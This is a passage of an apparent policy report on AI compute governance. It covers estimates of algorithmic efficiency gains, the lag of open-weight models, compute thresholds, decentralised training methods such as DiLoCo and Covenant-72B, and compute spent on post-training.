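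### Estimates from loss curves

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and researchers fit the other constants to data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra text, and that both grow exponentially with time. They fitted this version of the formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023.

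"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold saving each year. The plausible range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly savings of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. The central rate compounds to a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison between models in the paper's data showed a saving close to that. The paper warns that its results are not good evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

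The method also wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. It covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, and leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The threefold figure is therefore mainly useful as a record of past progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate, which is based on training loss, with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of the price of running open models found about threefold. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one figure is an executive's impression and the other measures price rather than training loss.

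### Estimates from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test for models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to compute:

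capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability extra compute adds when the software stays the same, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta applied the same methods at several sizes within each family. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

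The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute adds little capability, better software must explain more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a saving of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the saving ranges from a factor of 1 (no saving) to 50. The three estimates of k rest on only twelve models in total.

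The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early models could reach it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain nearly everything, because an early model might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

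### Estimates of catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), directly measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of many capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is about 60-fold a year.

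The individual slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary is precise. One reader objected that the method exaggerates progress when the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed. Leaving out two suspected cases, Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The objection still applies to particular pairs of models. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released less than seven months later with about the same score, took 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, so Grok 4 probably used much more compute than that level required. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

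Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that a result is possible and can learn from existing models, for example by training on their outputs. MIRI forecast a twentyfold reduction in the training compute needed over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. On this basis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* predicted that by September 29, 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp using around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for the original. About 60 H100s could perform that much training in 90 days. The index used for the prediction has since changed, so checking the result requires scoring old and new models on the same version.

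| Estimate | What it measures | Central saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores of leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200, for the forecast |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal essay, the author's best guess is that efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two designs that look fairly similar. He attributes much of the difference to better training data.

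### Whether small developers get the same gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. They removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

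They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending this trend to typical 2023 compute budgets and adding the other innovations gives a total saving of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. At 10^16 FLOP, the saving could be as low as 20-fold. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of the 3,360-fold saving on a logarithmic scale.

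If this is right, developers with big clusters have gained far more from new algorithms than developers with small ones, and much of the measured progress came from spending more on compute. The rate also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is a standard transformer. A regulator who wants to know how quickly GPT-4's abilities will spread therefore needs a rate with GPT-4 as the baseline.

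The extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. It also stops at 2023 and does not test the effects of better data or training for reasoning. Some more recent models have outscored GPT-4 with much less training compute. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of the benchmark scale described above. Epoch AI lists eight models from 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that scored between 141 and 148 with 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

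A run of that size takes 1,300 to 1,900 H100s for 90 days and draws two to three megawatts, which is hard to notice from outside. All eight models also fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, although each is far more capable than GPT-4, which exceeds it.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how older capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. In their model, money buys operations and operations produce performance:

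performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with algorithms. Progress in either has an access effect, because reaching a given performance costs less and more developers can do it. In an early example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Progress in either also has a performance effect, because the same investment buys a better model.

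The next table shows the access effect for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP and costs $100 million to train today. The last column also assumes that hardware performance per dollar grows by 37% a year.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Time until the same result needs less than 10^25 FLOP | H100s for a 90-day run after three years (32,000 today) | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 32,000 | $39 million |
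| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1,200 | $1.4 million |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 150 | $0.18 million |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 8 | $9,500 |

The last row is not a sensible forecast, because MIRI's slopes come from at most two and a half years of data, often from a handful of models, and nothing suggests that such savings can compound for three more years at every level of capability. But the middle rows are still a problem for a rule based on visible clusters. The run fits within the remote-access rule's limit of about 750 H100s after 3.4 years at threefold progress a year, and after 2.1 years at sixfold.

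Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a capability spreads using a large investor, a secondary developer and a group with very little compute. Suppose the large investor spends $100 million on a result, the secondary developer can spend $10 million and the small group $100,000. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware keeps getting cheaper, the secondary developer can afford the same result after about 1.6 years and the small group after about 4.9. If efficiency grows sixfold each year instead, the waits fall to about 1.1 and 3.3 years.

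Under the performance effect, a developer still spending $100 million after three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware gets what would cost $6.9 billion today. The leaders are also increasing their spending. If a leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold. A rival on a fixed budget gets the same threefold improvement in algorithms but only 1.37 times as much hardware, so its effective compute grows about 4.1-fold. The leader's advantage therefore grows by about 3.6 times a year, entirely because of the difference in hardware.

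In practice, the benefits are unlikely to be equal. Leading developers publish less about their methods than they did in 2019, and the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe would favour them further. But Pilz and colleagues note that followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain.

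A similar ceiling matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model good enough to help someone make a weapon remains so after leading developers have built better ones. Those better models may help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before an attacker does. Pilz and colleagues think this may not work in biology, where even a better model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped design.

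### Concentration at the frontier

While older capabilities spread, the five largest owners have increased their share of the world's AI compute to 71%. If the owner of Colossus 2, the largest known site, used all of it for one run at 40% utilisation, it could perform roughly 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is 35 times the threshold in the revoked American order.

Counting the models above each legal threshold is harder because developers rarely disclose training compute. Epoch AI's list gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. The number of models above a fixed threshold almost certainly rises each year, since a developer whose training compute grows fivefold annually goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. A regulator could keep the number of covered models small by raising the threshold as fast as training compute grows, but it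 would then exempt models as capable as the ones it examined a year earlier.

### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and run it without a training cluster. Pilz and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible and immediately removes the cost barrier, however expensive the original training was. Llama 3.1, for example, used more training compute than GPT-4, so its release spread GPT-4's level of ability without any reduction in the compute used for training.

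Estimates of the lag in 2026 depend on what is being tested:

- **General ability.** Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, a gap of 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.
- **Cyber skills.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open one.
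- **Visual reasoning.** On a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months in September.

*How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public benchmarks could therefore be seven or eight months. Some of the difference may come from companies hosting open models badly, which would lower the models' scores on private benchmarks.

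A lag in months is also a poor measure of the remaining difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind the first closed model with the same score. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60.

Even the longer estimates of the lag between closed and open models in 2026 are shorter than the lag in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. The 2026 lag is also shorter than the time algorithmic progress takes to reduce the compute needed for a capability tenfold, which is 1.3 years at sixfold progress a year and 2.1 years at threefold. Capabilities that open models reach therefore spread faster through publication than through algorithmic progress, and publication depends on the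 release decisions of a few companies.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models often outperform older and much larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run. She concluded that the compute thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk.

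Heim and Koessler defend a more limited use of training compute, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. This filter is applied before there is a model to test. They think the developer's obligations should then depend on the results of that examination and on other evidence about the model.

Hooker's argument is strong against a fixed threshold that is supposed to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The eight models below 10^25 FLOP are the kind of case she had in mind, though their benchmark scores do not prove that any of them is dangerous. Her argument is weaker against a filter for new capabilities, because the largest developers usually reach those first. Such a filter lets officials examine a capability early, but they cannot use it to predict who will reproduce that capability later.

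### How the trends bear on the five claims

| Trend | Claims it supports | Claims it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold yearly growth in frontier compute | Large compute | None directly |
| Concentrated ownership and very large sites | Few places, findable sites | None |
| Larger gains from algorithms at larger scale | Large compute | None, if the extrapolation holds |
| Catch-up progress | None | Danger only at scale; for trailing capability, also large compute, few places, findable sites and identifiable users |
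| Short open-weight lag | None | Danger only at scale |

Catch-up progress makes users harder to identify because more customers can afford the necessary hardware, and each rents less of it. The first four claims still largely hold for the newest models. A government can therefore still use a cluster rule to learn where new capabilities are likely to appear, but it has limited time to test them and prepare defences. If developers keep a capability closed, the government has roughly one to two years, by the central estimates, before a tenth of the compute is enough to reproduce it. If the capability appears in an open-weight model, the government may have only four to eight months.

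## Judging whether training can be spread over many sites

Distributed training splits a single training run across several sites. A company can do this by linking its own large data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their chips over the public internet. Kryś and colleagues warn that policy discussions often confuse the two cases. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey, calls the first "organizational" and the second "community-driven".

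The distinction matters to a regulator because a company's linked sites are still enormous buildings with a known owner, while a training run over the internet may use one server in each of twenty places. But the largest published internet run used only about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4.

### How much data the sites have to exchange

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites must average their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, one adjustment is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes four seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 27 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. A training step typically takes seconds, so chips on the slower link would spend nearly all their time waiting.

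Suppose the sites exchange adjustments only every 100 steps and compress them 16-fold, which cuts average traffic 1,600-fold. Each exchange is then 12.5 gigabytes and takes 100 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites compute for about 17 minutes between exchanges, or 91% of the time. Sending and receiving can double the transfer time, but the run is still practical.

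A large company can avoid the problem by paying for faster links. Developers with ordinary internet connections have to reduce the traffic.

### One company linking its own sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run using data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in roughly 100 days, about 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

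The run uses ordinary data parallelism, with the data centres exchanging adjustments after every step. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange so that training takes at most 5% longer. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the cable. Transmitting the adjustments takes most of the remaining time, even at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

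Companies have already tried spreading training over multiple sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The main reason to spread a training run over many sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that power is easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. Epoch AI reports that American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. But long links between sites add points of failure, and each site needs its own permits and staff. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can and to link sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

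A regulator could still see all 23 sites. The smallest would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GB200s, with a combined speed of 2.75 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is nearly three times the cluster threshold in the revoked American order, so the owner would have had to report every site even though the order counted each one separately. A single-site threshold can miss smaller runs, because each site's share can fall below it. The November 2026 remote-access rule addresses this by adding linked data centres together.

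### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training lets groups of chips train for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, often 30 to 500, on its own share of the text. An ordinary training algorithm, the inner optimiser, adjusts the parameters at each step. The sites do not communicate.
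3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything the site learned during the round.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. It has momentum, meaning that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
6. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

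If θ is the shared model and θ_m is site m's copy at the end of the round, the update is:

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, average of (θ − θ_m))

The outer optimiser would average the sites' models if it used full step size and no momentum. Momentum gives much better results than averaging. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that training across eight groups of chips performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

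DiLoCo reduces average traffic, but the sites still send the whole model at once at the end of each round. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in four bits. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 for ordinary data parallelism. The simulation left out delays inside each data centre, and the paper's real training runs used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

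The pieces of the method also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping training and communication without dividing the model into parts. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way broke down after about 900 steps in one configuration and 500 in another.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site trains at its own speed and sends parts of its model to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of sites, then briefly for any others that are nearly ready. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others continue training, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

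The researchers simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, with each chip breaking down about once a year. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed machines. The researchers used only thousands of real chips, so the result for 1.2 million is a projection. The method also let two generations of Google's chips work together with little loss of quality. Reliability and the use of older hardware therefore give large companies reasons to adopt low-communication training even where their links are fast.

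### What less communication costs in quality

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training on the same models and amounts of text. DiLoCo's copies of the model exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss, with positive numbers meaning DiLoCo did worse.

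| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of copies. A small difference in loss can represent a good deal of compute. By the paper's fitted relationship between model size and loss, a conventional run could, with about a fifth less compute, match the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight copies.

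Epoch AI compares DiLoCo training with eight copies of the model to DiLoCo training with one, which does slightly better than ordinary training. Against this baseline it finds a larger penalty, equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Extending that pattern to 10,000 participants, it estimates that a training run over the internet would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. This is only a rough guide to the losses in a very large network of small contributors, because it extrapolates so far from eight copies.

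Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast the links must be to train a model the size of Llama 3.1. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 2 gigabits per second.

The evidence on quality comes from much smaller runs than those at the frontier. Training the 10-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Decoupled DiLoCo reports training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That model's average score on text benchmarks was within half a point of the conventionally trained version's. Grok 4's estimated training compute is more than 16,000 times that of the 5-billion-parameter run.

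### Training runs over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. Thirty contributors supplied up to 112 H100s at a time over 42 days. The machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges of data. When all the machines were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, so the chips were computing 96% of the time. When they were spread across the world, it took 469 seconds, and the share fell to 83%. Individual machines could join or leave during training, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

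In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. They call it the largest run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn a reward through a blockchain, whereas INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors. An automated validator checked whether each contribution improved the model and chose up to 20 for each round. On average, 16.9 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part overall.

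| Run | Model and text | Compute | Participants | Result against centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 copies, one company | Loss 0.29% higher than a matched run |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 30 contributors | No matched run; 37.5% on MMLU, against 46.9% for LLaMA-13B |
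| Consilience | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved contributors | No matched run; 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | At least 70 | No matched run; 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.5% for LLM360 K2 |

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. Consilience, an earlier model that Nous Research trained over the internet, did no better than guessing at the checkpoint Lidin and colleagues tested. Covenant-72B did much better. Its closest centralised comparison, LLM360 K2, has 65 billion parameters and trained on somewhat more text. K2 beat Covenant-72B on four of the seven tests, but the two models learned from different data, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. The other comparison was Llama 2, a model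 from 2023.

In each round of Covenant-72B, participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. But the amount of text processed per round implies that the chips ran at only about 24% of their rated 16-bit speed. INTELLECT-1's chips ran at 36% to 41% of theirs.

The reported connection speeds also look too low. Lidin and colleagues compressed each update more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. If the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, the download would take about 75 seconds. Participants therefore probably needed connections of around 4 gigabits per second, much faster than an ordinary home connection.

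Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s. By the methods used earlier for clusters, that hardware costs roughly half a million dollars and draws about 18 kilowatts. No satellite could pick out such a machine. But the project was easy to find because it recruited openly, registered participants on a public blockchain and stored their updates with one commercial provider. A secret run would have much more trouble getting strangers to contribute hardware.

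Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. It needs less coordination than earlier stages and may be better suited to training over the internet, as *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues.

### The gap to the frontier

Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that training compute had been growing about 20-fold a year for the largest internet runs and fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in five years. If compute for internet runs grows only tenfold a year, the gap halves each year and closes in ten years.

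The 20-fold rate may be too high. Epoch AI also reports total growth of 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 14-fold a year over five years. More recent growth looks slower still. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which was reported about 15 months earlier, so compute grew about fivefold a year between them. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if that pace continued, internet training would never catch up.

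The 1,000-fold gap is also out of date, because Grok 4 came out about eight months before the Covenant-72B report. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gap was about 3,000-fold by March 2026.

A comparison of computing speed supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the published batch sizes imply only about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 20 participants, which is about 3,500 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate of how far such networks could grow also fits the lower speed, so the higher one may be a mistake.

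The next table counts years from March 2026, starts from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and assumes frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Reach 10^25 FLOP | Reach 10^26 FLOP | Close a 1,000-fold gap | Close a 3,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 14-fold | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 5-fold | 1.9 | 3.3 | Never | Never |

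Even the five-year result is hard to believe. By then a frontier run would take about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which would require some 480 million H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That would be about 12% of the world's stock of AI chips if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, whereas Covenant-72B used around a thousandth of 1%. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips starts to limit training above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, so the trend for frontier runs may not last that long either.

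Epoch AI used earlier projects that pooled computers to estimate a more realistic upper limit. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training used. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, and at 40% utilisation the total would be only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

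From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, they would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in 2.8 years. This supports Epoch AI's expectation that internet training will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

Fixed legal thresholds are much closer. At fivefold growth, training runs over the internet would cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold around early 2028. About six months earlier, they would reach the 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the efficient 2025 and 2026 models that outscored GPT-4. Matching those models' abilities would also require comparable data and skill. INTELLECT-1 scored only about 98 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

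### What regulators could still control

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about detection and about compute structuring, which means splitting one training run among several providers. Low-communication training makes structuring easier because the parts of the run exchange less data, so providers have fewer clues that the parts belong together.

They also worry that authorities could not stop a fully decentralised run. If participants coordinate directly and replace any machine that leaves, a government has no operator to give orders to and no central server to switch off. Nobody had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B, the largest run so far, still depended on a validator and a storage company. The concern is a reasonable warning about future networks, but it overstates how hard it would be to stop Covenant-72B.

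Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues more broadly that governments cannot govern compute as a category. This is persuasive for computing in general, which is in every office and phone, but less so for the advanced chips used in these training runs. Export rules already distinguish these chips by performance, and even Covenant-72B, which anyone could join, required each participant to supply eight of them.

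Others expect cost and coordination to keep frontier training centralised. Epoch AI argues that leading companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient data centres. Kryś and colleagues broadly agree and add that these companies can quickly adopt any useful method that internet projects develop. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to remain relevant, because low-communication training changes where developers can use chips but doesn't reduce how many they need.

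This argument is strong for the newest models but offers little reassurance about less advanced ones. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. These startups do not need to match the leading companies to produce a model that a regulator would want to know about. For such training runs, regulators will learn more from whoever sold or rented out the chips than from looking for the sites.

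## Counting compute used outside a single large training run

Until 2024, developers spent nearly all of a language model's training compute on pre-training, the long first stage. The later stages, known as post-training, took only about 1% as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A regulator who identified the pre-training run would therefore have accounted for almost all of the model's training compute.

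It is no longer safe to assume that a model's capabilities come from a single large training run, because developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, extra computation when the model answers, training on a stronger model's outputs, and further training of open-weight models. Laws differ on which of these uses of compute they count.

### A better model from a smaller run

Epoch AI finds that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong post, implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. If both estimates are right,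 GPT-4.5 is above California's threshold of 10^26 and GPT-5 is below it.

The saving came from methods that developers introduced around September 2024 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance while spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

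Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A regulator watching OpenAI's clusters would have seen the amount of hardware grow, but no single job that accounted for it.

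The fall in training compute may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would then require a much larger total. About a year before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI therefore predicted that it would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

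### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, usually in mathematics or programming. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Pre-training adjusts the model after every prediction, but Kryś and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can easily involve 1,000 prediction passes for each adjustment pass. At that ratio, generating attempts uses about 99.8% of the compute, even though an adjustment pass takes twice as much computation as a prediction pass.

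The chips that generate attempts return only text and scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of adjustments. They also need less memory than chips used for training. For example, Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1.

*INTELLECT-2* describes how the company Prime Intellect used this to train a 32-billion-parameter model with chips from anyone who wanted to join:

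1. Trusted central machines send the current model to contributors through relay servers.
2. Contributors generate attempts at problems that the software assigns to them, so they cannot pick easy ones.
3. A validator checks that each contributor used the right model. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the attempts.
4. The central machines use the checked attempts to update the model, while contributors keep working.

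Contributors supplied most of the compute, and consumer graphics chips were good enough for the work. But contributors had to download each new version of the model, which is about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and takes nearly an hour and a half to download on a 100-megabit home connection. The project usually rejected attempts from outdated versions.

Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-2 achieved better results than QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though this may have been due to a more general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the scattered hardware. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on INTELLECT-2's successor, also describes software that generates attempts and updates the model at the same time. Developers can use this design inside one data centre too,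 so it is not evidence of a decentralised run.

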